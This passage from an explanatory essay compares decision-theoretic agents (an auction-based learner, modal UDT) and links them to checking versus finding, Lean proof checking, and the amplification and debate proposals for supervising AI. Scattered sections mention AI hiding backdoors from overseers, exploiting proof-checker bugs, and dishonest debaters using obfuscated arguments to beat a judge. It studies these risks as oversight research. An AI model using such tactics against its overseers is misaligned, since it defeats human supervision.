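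The honest hypothesis gets back what it pays, so it always has enough to bid again. The boastful hypothesis loses its whole bid each time it wins, and to win again it must save up more than 0.5 from ever smaller allowances. Its next wins after round 8 are in rounds 13, 22, 36, 60 and 99. The agent earns 45 of a possible 50 in the first 100 rounds and 493 of a possible 500 in the first 1,000, where the boastful hypothesis wins only 14 times.

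The run also shows why the auction meets both conditions. A hypothesis can overpay only with money from its allowances, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. In this run, the allowances total about 7.2 after 1,000 rounds, or 0.007 per round. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the winning bid but can't afford to bid that much, it must have spent its allowances on failed tests. The auction lets any hypothesis bid and charges it afterwards for false promises, whereas AIXItl requires a proof that a hypothesis never overrates itself.

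### What the agent earns

The theorem closest to the matching guarantee concerns options with a guaranteed payoff. Suppose that in every round a fast program can identify an option and calculate an amount L that the agent is sure to get, at minimum, by taking it. Then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of these amounts. To prove this, consider the hypothesis that recommends the option and promises L. This hypothesis never breaks a promise, so from some round on the agent's estimate is at least L. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, it earns that much on average. The option must actually pay at least L, but the theorem doesn't require a proof that it will. By a similar theorem, if an option's payoffs look random to every program as fast as the agent, like the digits of π, the agent earns at least their mean.

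Suppose that in every round, action 1 pays $10 if a sound system S is consistent, and action 2 pays $5. Count $10 as a reward of 1. A hypothesis that recommends action 1 and promises a reward of 1 is then always right, because every sound system is consistent. By the first theorem, the agent takes action 1 in all but a vanishing share of rounds, and it needs no axiom about consistency to do so. Modal UDT gets only $5 if S is the proof system it uses.

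The agent also learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, provided that the predictor foresees its tests too. The usual standard in the theory of repeated choice is to minimise regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned from another option. Oesterheld and colleagues criticise this standard using a variant of Newcomb's problem. In their variant, an agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes the second earns 0.25 with no regret. The agent that earns less therefore does better by the usual standard.

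The Simplified Adversarial Offer is this setting's version of an evil problem. One option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the certain 1/2, and otherwise 0. Whenever the agent takes the second option it gets nothing, so any hypothesis that recommends this option and promises a reward fails its tests, and the agent ends up choosing the certain 1/2. A different program could take the second option and get 1. That possibility doesn't violate the BRIA conditions, because a hypothesis gets credit only for what *this* agent earns by following its advice. The theory therefore doesn't need to assume that problems are fair. It is also closer than the matching guarantee to a test of whether the same agent would have done better by acting differently.

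Soares was right that diagonalisation doesn't depend on logic. Suppose the hypotheses are all programs within some time limit, and the agent runs within that limit too. One hypothesis can then compute the agent's choice, recommend something else and promise the maximum reward, 1. Unless the agent almost always expects a reward of 1 itself, it repeatedly rejects this hypothesis without ever testing it. So a BRIA must take longer to run than the hypotheses it evaluates, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that its running time need exceed the limit only by a factor that grows as slowly as we like.

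### Tests that give the wrong impression

Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas agents that minimise regret learn to defect. More generally, for any pattern of play that gives each agent more than it could secure alone, some pairs of BRIAs come arbitrarily close to it. The theorem doesn't show that all pairs do.

The second condition has a weakness, because a rival can acquire a bad record even if its advice would usually have worked. In the proof, Oesterheld and colleagues construct two agents that cooperate in most rounds. Occasionally one agent tests the hypotheses that recommend defection and promise more than it expects, and the other agent defects in exactly those rounds. The hypotheses fail their tests, although defecting in an ordinary round would have given a higher payoff. This can't happen to the hypothesis in the theorem about guaranteed payoffs,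 because it keeps its promise in whichever rounds the agent tests it.

### Trusting a pattern before anyone proves it

In his reply to the reviewers, Soares pointed to a forthcoming MIRI result about reasoners that are uncertain about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) imagines programs called traders that buy and sell shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true, and its price on day n is the probability the reasoner gives the statement that day. A slow process publishes theorems as it proves them. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit, and the paper gives an algorithm for one.

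Such a reasoner learns to trust statements long before it sees their proofs. Suppose a fast program prints an endless list of provable statements, but the proofs soon become so long that the proof of the nth statement arrives far later than day n. The reasoner's probability for the nth statement on day n still approaches 1 as n grows. If it didn't, the price of a share would fall below some fixed amount under a dollar, say 95 cents, again and again. A trader could buy a share at that price, wait for the proof, collect the dollar and repeat, without risking more than a dollar. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verifies enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start believing the next ones.

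The traders play the same part as the hypotheses in the auction. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) treats both results as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, roughly the idea that nobody can consistently beat the market. But a logical inductor only assigns probabilities. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, it can't be turned into an agent simply by taking the option with the highest expected reward, because of the familiar difficulty with actions the agent doesn't take. Occasionally choosing at random would help, but they don't want rationality to require randomness.

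### Compared with the matching guarantee

A builder who uses the auction has to choose the class of hypotheses and their order, but doesn't have to choose axioms. A false axiom can mislead modal UDT every time. A false hypothesis does less harm because it loses its wealth and then wins less and less often. The agent also benefits from good advice that no proof system available to it could confirm.

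However, the guarantee holds only in the limit. An agent could choose badly for the first million rounds and still meet both conditions, so the conditions don't constrain a decision that comes up only once. Modal UDT's guarantee, by contrast, applies to the first problem it faces.

A hypothesis can wait a very long time before it is able to win an auction. For an infinite list of hypotheses, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest an allowance of 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. Hypothesis number 1,000 then gets a millionth of the first one's allowance. If it has to save 0.5 before it can win, it needs more than 10^200,000 rounds. With 1/√n in place of 1/n, the wait drops to about 60 billion rounds, but the agent may overestimate more in the meantime. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers had complained about asymptotic results of this type and wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves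 reasonably. Logical induction has the same problem. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that their convergence bounds are poor, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

A failed test also loses the agent reward. In the theory it loses at most 1, because the agent aims only at the current round's reward. Outside the theory, a single choice can leave only poor options in every later round. If a hypothesis recommends such a choice and keeps promising the maximum reward, its allowances eventually let it outbid any rival that promises less, and the agent then makes that choice to test the promise.

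## Is this a case of checking being easier than finding?

Modal UDT does as well as a rival once it can prove what the rival chooses and what payoff it gets, even if Modal UDT could never have come up with the rival's method. This looks like the familiar verification–generation gap, where checking an answer takes far less work than producing one.

Factoring is the standard example of checking being easier than finding. Given only the product of two 1,000-digit primes, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second (*Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, 2024).

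Complexity theory makes the idea precise for yes-or-no questions. A type of question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a fairly short text that a program can check quickly. ("Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the question.) "Does N have a factor between 2 and k?" is in NP, with the factor as the certificate. The class P contains the questions that a program can answer quickly without any certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. P ≠ NP is the widely believed conjecture that some questions in NP are not in P.

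Whether a statement has a proof of at most L characters is also an NP question, with the proof as the certificate, if we count L as the length of the question. Modal UDT with a cutoff runs this test for every action and outcome by searching through exponentially many texts, each quick to check. Without a cutoff, the gap between checking and finding has no limit, because a program can check any finished proof in PA, but no program can tell for every statement whether a proof exists.

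### What a rival's choice is worth as a hint

Telling modal UDT to try action 7 because a successful rival takes it saves no work, whereas a similar hint in factoring saves nearly all the work. With ten actions and four outcomes, the agent asks the oracle at most 40 questions. These already include the ones about action 7, and the agent does no computation to get the answers.

A true fact about the rival can still help the agent, as with the contrary rival on modal UDT's evil problem, but only because it lets the agent prove a payoff. Merely suggesting that the agent try the rival's action would not help.

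An oracle would also make finding factors about as easy as checking them. We could ask it whether the product has a 1,000-digit factor that begins with 1, then with 2, and so on, fixing one digit at a time. That takes at most ten questions per digit, or about 10,000. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* studies language models that get similar help from a verifier, which can decide whether the beginning of a text has an acceptable continuation. Even in very simple settings, such a verifier can make an intractable problem tractable. Modal UDT's oracle answers the same kind of question about proofs, so the theorem assumes away the search that would normally make finding harder than checking.

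The oracle can't supply a proof that doesn't exist. When the choice between $5 and $10 depends on the consistency of the agent's own proof system, a rival that always takes action 1 picks the best action without any reasoning. The agent can never prove that this action pays $10, so in this case checking is harder than finding.

The usual gap between checking and finding does appear when there are many actions and little time. Imagine a safe that opens for anyone who enters a 1,000-digit factor of a given number, where each possible entry is an action. If a rival knows a factor, a short proof by division shows that entering it opens the safe. An agent with a cutoff has to find this proof among all texts of that length, and since the proof contains the factor, finding it is also finding the action. If the rival hands over the proof, the agent only has to check it. (Levin search relies on this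 kind of gap, but it tests the answer directly instead of checking a proof.) The proof should be about the action's payoff for *anyone* who takes it, because a proof about the agent's own choice may be spurious.

Under the matching guarantee, checking can therefore get an agent up to the best payoff its axioms can establish. The guarantee doesn't imply that checking is easy, or easier than finding.

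### Proofs, searches and plans without proofs

People who say that checking is easy may have any of three tasks in mind. They differ a great deal in difficulty, as we can see from a program that is supposed to halt, meaning that it eventually stops:

| Task | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a finished proof | Going through a proof that the program halts | Moderate for the length of the proof |
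| Finding a proof | Searching for such a proof | No computable limit on the search |
| Judging without a proof | Deciding from the source code whether it halts | No program gets every case right |

The matching guarantee depends on whether a proof exists, but a search with a fixed budget may almost never find a proof that exists, as Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato (2026) note in *Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works*. They study the probability that a particular prover finds an accepted proof within a given number of calls to the checker, on the problems it actually receives. These problems are far from random, because mathematicians reuse definitions and patterns of proof. An AI prover can therefore learn which steps tend to lead to a proof, even though proof search is intractable in the worst case.

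Under some assumptions about the training data, Sonoda and colleagues bound how far such a prover's probability of success can fall below an ideal prover's. The difference is at most twice the error in its estimates of how promising each step is, times the average number of steps it takes. With an error of 0.001 and an average of 50 steps, the prover succeeds at most 10 percentage points less often than the ideal one. The bound covers only problems like those in training. If we replaced modal UDT's oracle with such a prover, the agent would lose its guarantee on unfamiliar problems, including any that someone designed to defeat it.

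In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a precise version of the common belief that discovering true claims about a program is harder than checking claims someone else has proposed.

### The dispute between Wentworth and Christiano

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, denies that checking is generally easier than finding. He thinks the intuition comes from problems in NP, which are easy to check by definition. His counterexample is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no program can decide for every program whether it halts.

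Christiano replied that this compares making an easy case with judging a borderline one. Suppose he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The person making it can pile up twelve inches and be sure it is tall enough. If they deliver 6.0000001 inches, he would need very precise instruments to check, but he can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt.

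Some of the disagreement comes from the word "finding". In factoring, the solver has to answer a question that someone else chose, whereas the programmer in Wentworth's example chooses the program and can pick one that is easy to understand. Similarly, it is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two primes, but recognising one seems to require factoring it, unless the maker supplies the primes.

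One participant in the discussion pointed out that, for a fixed question, checking can't be harder than finding if we can choose what counts as a proof, because the checker can ignore whatever it receives and run the finder's method itself. So the difficulty in Wentworth's example arises because the programmer hands over the program without explaining why it halts, whereas Christiano's customer can insist on an explanation.

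Wentworth has a stronger argument when the maker may be hostile. Suppose a contractor delivers a large piece of C code, and the client wants to know whether it does what they asked and whether it has security holes. The client has to consider every possible input, while a dishonest contractor needs to hide only one flaw. Formal verification is meant to settle both questions, but Wentworth thinks stating what the client wants in a formal language is often at least as much work as writing the code.

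Christiano answered by applying his principle a second time. Finding a security hole is hard, but confirming one is usually easy once somebody has pointed it out, and AI systems can help point holes out. Debate, a proposal for supervising AI, relies on the same idea. He asked for an example of software with a hole that is hard to confirm even after someone explains it. Wentworth replied that we would rarely notice such examples even if they were common. As indirect evidence he mentioned juries, which he considers so unreliable that people must often fail to recognise an error when a lawyer explains it. Another participant thought juries probably go wrong mostly for other reasons.

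A further objection in the same discussion seems harder to answer. Confirming flaws one by one never establishes that none are left. An input that exploits a hole in some code is a short proof that the hole exists, but there may be no short proof that the code has no holes. A client who fixes every reported flaw is still relying on the reporters to have found them all.

Like Christiano's customer, modal UDT relies only on payoffs it can prove. Its example shows that an agent that insists on proof may settle for $5 when $10 is available. Sending work back is therefore a good policy if most valuable work can come with reasons the customer can check. Wentworth doubts this. He thinks the properties that are easy to check don't include everything people need from an AI system, and the halting example alone doesn't settle that.

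### Language models as checkers

Researchers have measured the gap in language models, but they define it in different ways. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), a model writes K answers to each question and a verifier picks one. The gap is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the K, minus the share for which the verifier picks a correct one. If those shares are 80% and 60%, the gap is 20 percentage points. A large gap in this sense means the checking is weak, since the verifier fails to select correct answers that the model has produced.

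*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) uses the term in its more common sense, for models that are better at checking outputs than producing them. It distinguishes factual gaps from computational ones, such as factoring, and from aesthetic ones, such as recognising good prose without being able to write it. A factual gap is like finding it easier to pick a name from a list than to recall it.

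To control what the models had seen, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. They trained eight open models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. The models came from four families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. During training, they asked each model to produce the missing answer, accept the correct answer and reject a wrong one.

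All the models learned to check a fact before they could produce it. At some points, a model's checking was well above chance while its production was near zero. Further training on unrelated facts damaged production more than checking. The researchers then trained the models on a changed version of each fact. The models produced the new answer, but when asked to check, they accepted both the new and old answers.

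Tests on OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern for real data from 2002 to 2024. The questions covered closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The models could neither state nor check a result when little had been written about the event. With more coverage they could check it, and with still more they could also state it. They never became fully able to state the lottery numbers, which get the least coverage.

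These results support Christiano's side less than they may seem to. The models judge answers without a proof, and their judgments come from the same training as their answers. A checker of finished proofs couldn't make the error of accepting two incompatible answers unless its axioms were inconsistent or it had a bug. Also, guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but almost none of the open ones. Davidson and colleagues allow for this by measuring how far checking exceeds the best constant guess. Even so, a gap between checking and finding on recall tasks is weak evidence about whether a model could detect a hidden flaw in a plan.

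### What a computer-checked proof costs

Computer-checked mathematics offers much better evidence about finished proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says where the zeta function can equal zero. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it correct. A person reading one line per second without a break would have needed 197 days.

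*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the time two independent checkers took to accept the raw proof, which fills 61.6 gigabytes. Nanoda took just under 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, equivalent to about 37 hours on a single thread. Con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 threads, equivalent to about 3.5 hours on one.

A weaker statement can take much more computing time to check. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), another Lean library confirms the hypothesis only for zeros up to height 10⁸, and building it took over 240,000 processor hours on a supercomputer. Building a library involves more than checking its exported proof, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that the computing time needed for checking depends on the proof and not on how important or general the theorem is.

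Writing a formal proof takes longer than checking one, even if mathematicians already know the argument. Andrew Wiles published his 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and it took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude worked for 11 days to write a Lean proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard then tried to check it on his own computer and ran out of memory. He writes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that he succeeded after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

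Checking also requires a reliable checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an AI try this without being told to, but he wrote the checker con-leche partly in response. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it never accepts a false proof. The proof had to rely on some outside assumption, for the same reason that PA can't prove its own consistency.

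Proving software correct used to take so much work that it was practical only for a few important programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a program that translates C code into machine code, which took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines to prove correct. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to the news site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed some 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, and prepared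 fixes.

These proofs show that a certain type of flaw is absent, which is the kind of certificate Christiano's second reply lacked. The client doesn't have to trust Claude or repeat its search, but does have to know which flaws the proofs rule out.

### A proof covers only what its statement says

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs about the 123 libraries cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one kind of processor running Linux. They show that, within those limits, the programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that the libraries compute the right results.

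Bugs can also lie outside the scope of a proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes 105 million test runs of a program with correctness proofs in Lean. The program's own code had no memory errors, but the tests found two bugs in parts that the proofs didn't cover.

In mathematics, the difficulty is making sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026, he counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. Understanding the formal statement of the classification of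 finite simple groups requires understanding about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case. Its formal statement is two lines long and is in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), sixteen months before the proof appeared. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement, so nobody had to understand the proof's 17 million lines to know what it proves.

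Most software has no such statement to prove. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) examined AI-written programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against stated guarantees about its results. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier team's method on 164 programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those accepted included no guarantee about their results, and only 1.9% included one that referred to the separate specification of the task. So for most programs, the verifier confirmed little more than that the code was well formed and would finish.

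Vempaty and colleagues point out that a promise can be meaningful without referring to the specification, so the 1.9% doesn't measure how many programs were correct. The earlier team's instructions also hadn't asked for promises that refer to the specification. In Vempaty and colleagues' own system, every proof must refer to it, but 11.5% of the verified programs on one set of tasks and 14.8% on another still failed hidden tests. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires the result to be at least 0. Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0, and the verifier accepts it.

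Modal UDT avoids this difficulty because the theory gives it the universe as a list of formulas, with the outcomes already ranked. Anyone building such an agent would have to write that list. If the formulas left something out, as the specification for the largest number does, the guarantee would still hold for the universe the formulas describe, but it might not hold for the actual one.

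## What do amplification and debate share with the guarantee?

Nobody can write down a complete, ranked list of outcomes for most of what people want from an AI system. Amplification and debate, two proposals for supervising AI, instead rely on a person who judges one question at a time. Both are meant to let this weaker judge get results as good as a stronger system's, much as modal UDT matches any rival whose results it can prove. Christiano suggested the matching guarantee in 2014 and co-wrote the 2018 papers that introduced the two methods. The papers discussed below don't connect either method with modal UDT, so the comparison is an interpretation.

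### One round of amplification

Some tasks are too large for anyone to demonstrate or judge alone, such as setting economic policy or securing a big computer network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, propose that a person H can still train an AI model X on such tasks, with copies of X as assistants. One round of *iterated amplification* goes like this:

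1. Pick a question Q.
2. H thinks of an easier question that would help, and a copy of X answers it. H repeats this a fixed number of times.
3. H combines the subanswers into an answer A.
4. X learns to give the answer A when someone asks Q directly.

H's time is limited, so a second model learns to imitate how H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. It then produces most of the training examples.

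One of their test tasks uses a table that maps each number from 1 to 64 to a number in the same range, and asks where a given number ends up after the table is applied up to 64 times. Suppose X can already handle four applications. To find out where x goes after eight, H can ask X where x goes after four, get the answer y, and ask where y goes after four. Once X has learned enough of these answers, it can handle eight applications by itself, and H can use it to answer questions about sixteen. Six such doublings lead from one application to 64, and for each question H only has to use the first answer in a second question.

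Christiano and colleagues tried five tasks of this kind, with a hand-written program in the role of H. Models trained by amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as models trained in the ordinary way on correct answers, using about twice the computation per question. Amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break up a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Since a program did H's work, the experiments don't show whether people can break up real questions this way.

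No step in a round checks A against the truth, so H may build on a wrong answer that X learned earlier. If training adds an error rate of 0.1% at each stage and one wrong subanswer spoils the result, each doubling of the task can double the error rate and add another 0.1%. After six doublings, the error rate can reach 12.7%. Modal UDT avoids this problem because a proof can combine a million lemmas and still be as reliable as its axioms.

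### Knowing whatever the trained system knows

An overseer who knows less than the system it trains may reward the wrong things. For example, if the system designs a computer with a hidden backdoor, an overseer who can't recognise the backdoor may score the design highly. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano therefore asks for an overseer who is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation.

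It is hard to define what a computation knows. Christiano allows every reasonable way of reading beliefs into it, such as inferring from a chess program's moves which positions it considers won. To find out what the overseer A believes, we simply ask. He then compares the two sets of beliefs from the viewpoint of a third party with expectations 𝔼. Write 𝔼ᴬ and 𝔼ᶜ for the expectations of the overseer and the computation. The overseer *dominates* C if, for every bounded quantity Z and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of expectations,

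𝔼[Z | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[Z] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)].

Suppose A gives a bridge a 70% chance of lasting a century and C gives it 20%. If A dominates C, a third party who hears both numbers should still estimate 70%. If hearing C's 20% would lower the third party's estimate, C seems to know something A has missed.

No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, so Christiano lets the overseer A grow with the computation C, ideally by only a little. For instance, he hopes that a debate with n rounds dominates any fast computation with n − 1 rounds. Similarly, each system in the ladder of proof systems handles a choice that defeats the one below it.

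The agent is guaranteed to do at least as well as a rival only if the agent's system can prove the rival's choice and payoff. Christiano wants an overseer for whom something like this condition holds for every rival up to a certain size.

This is a demanding requirement, because a computation can be reliable without any argument for its reliability. Christiano's example is a program that searches for a simple image classifier, keeps one that works well on a set of labelled pictures, and then uses it on a new picture. We expect the classifier to be right because of its record. Modal UDT would ignore its output for lack of a proof, but Christiano's overseer must not. The overseer has to work out what the classifier has detected in the picture and infer from its past success that this information is good. Christiano thinks a sophisticated Bayesian reasoner could probably do this, though he calls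 the discussion speculative. He worries most about methods that work but whose comprehensible justification may be much longer than the method itself or may not exist.

Dominance is also weaker than soundness in that A only has to be trustworthy from the viewpoint of 𝔼, which may be mistaken, whereas modal UDT's axioms have to be true. Christiano is content with this because dominance would remove our reason to expect a disaster, even though one could still happen. A reader of the post objected that trust from a badly informed viewpoint is worth little. Christiano replied that he would find it fairly reassuring if someone who knew no chemistry expected an AI to behave well, but he agreed that the definition's dependence on a viewpoint was a flaw.

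### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. *AI safety via debate* (2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two AI systems see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most useful true information. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Whether this is true with human judges is an empirical question.

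Even a very short debate has something in common with the matching guarantee. Suppose Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on vacation, and the judge can reliably compare any two places. Alice names a place, and Bob wins if he names a better one. So to win, Alice must name a place at least as good as any Bob can find. Her position is like modal UDT's, with Bob in the role of all the rivals.

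Longer debates can settle harder questions. To see how much harder, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program J that runs in polynomial time:

- If J answers the question q directly, it can handle the questions in P.
- If a player may propose an x for J to check, the question becomes "is there an x such that J accepts (q, x)?", and this gives NP.
- If an opponent may reply with y, it becomes "is there an x such that J accepts (q, x, y) for every y?"

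Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE, the questions a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy, since they don't expect real AI systems to play perfectly. Whether GL proves a formula is also a PSPACE question. So in theory, a judge without an oracle could find out what modal UDT does on a modal decision problem by letting two perfect players debate each of the agent's checks.

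Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes below 16, when there are really 6. She has to split her count between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half where she is wrong:

| Range | Alice's claim | Her split | True split | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 | 12–15 |
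| 12–15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 1 + 0 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 15 |

Alice is now committed to the claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, and Bob wins. If she had split her total differently, the false count would have ended up somewhere else. The judge checks four additions and one number. For the primes below 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the debate would need only 1,000 splits. But Bob has to know the true count for each range, and the best counting method Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps.

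"AI safety via debate" also reports a test of debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only a few pixels. Two players saw the whole picture and took turns revealing one pixel each. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. The players chose their pixels by searching ahead, with full access to the judge.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest player wins if the liar needn't name a digit first | Honest player wins if the liar must |
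|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit therefore matters a lot, even though the liar could try all nine wrong digits and won if any succeeded. The game is easier for the honest player than a debate in words, because neither player can lie about a pixel.

### Giving the honest player enough time

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) keeps the computation needed for honesty manageable by considering only questions whose answers are assumed to have a written justification of T steps, which a person with enough time could check in full. Alice writes out the justification, Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

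In their theorem, honest players need on the order of T log T computing steps, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant as T grows. The judge may also cross-examine a player by questioning a fresh copy of it that can't see the earlier conversation, so a liar's copies may contradict each other.

Real judges are less consistent, so a further theorem treats each human judgement as random with a fixed probability. K measures how sensitive the answer is to these probabilities. If each one changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K·δ. The debate needs on the order of K² human judgements, so it saves effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

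For example, a researcher might ask an AI to review the studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in its method. If Bob challenges the estimate, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

"Close enough" is strict, though. With K = 1, the judge in the published protocol must detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability, which takes about 20 million samples of that single judgement by the protocol's formula. Irving and his co-authors also checked the theorem in Lean, with somewhat different constants. As with Hutter's fastest algorithm, a constant can still be far too large.

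The judge needs two opposing players because human judgement is a black box. In complexity theory, a single untrusted prover can convince a fast checker of the answer to any PSPACE question, but the standard method requires the question to be defined mathematically. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this result fails in general for computations that query a black box. The matching guarantee needs no opponent because the agent's proof system defines exactly what counts as a proof.

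### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A complete written justification may be too long to produce, or may not exist. Debates like the one about primes avoid this problem by spelling out only the disputed part. But a dishonest player can then use an *obfuscated argument*, which contains a flaw that neither player can locate.

Suppose a number with 2,000 digits is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime without revealing the factor. If he has to guess the range, his chance of being right is about one in ten each time, and about one in 100,000 for five times in a row. Once he guesses wrong, Alice's remaining claims are true and she wins, even if she doesn't know the factor either. A judge who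 knew the quick test could run it, so the example stands in for harder cases where no such test is available. This kind of argument, called an obfuscated argument, also came up without prompting in Beth Barnes's earlier experiments with debate.

Bob loses because the rules make him find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead make Alice show that Bob's doubts are wrong:

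1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to the ways in which the subclaims could jointly turn out true or false.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge the claim directly.

Bob's probability for each claim has to be consistent with the probabilities he gives to its parts and, at the end, with the human judgement. When Alice correctly predicts the direction of a mismatch, she earns a reward proportional to its size. The rewards are larger in later rounds.

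In the example with the ten ranges, Bob can answer that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be it. He then gives each of Alice's subclaims a 90% chance of being true, but no chance that all ten are true. Whichever range Alice picks probably contains no factor, so Bob's probability is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten and Bob answers the same way, the next error is at most about 1 point. So Alice gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself.

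The theorem has one part for an honest Alice and one for a dishonest Alice. Let d be the number of rounds after the first claim, and let ρ measure how sensitive her argument is to errors. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε.

- An honest Alice can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does, on all but a small share of questions. This requires that she can answer every subquestion correctly and that her argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ.
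- For any strategy of Alice's, Bob has a reply that limits her average payoff to her share of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small number η. This part needs neither condition.

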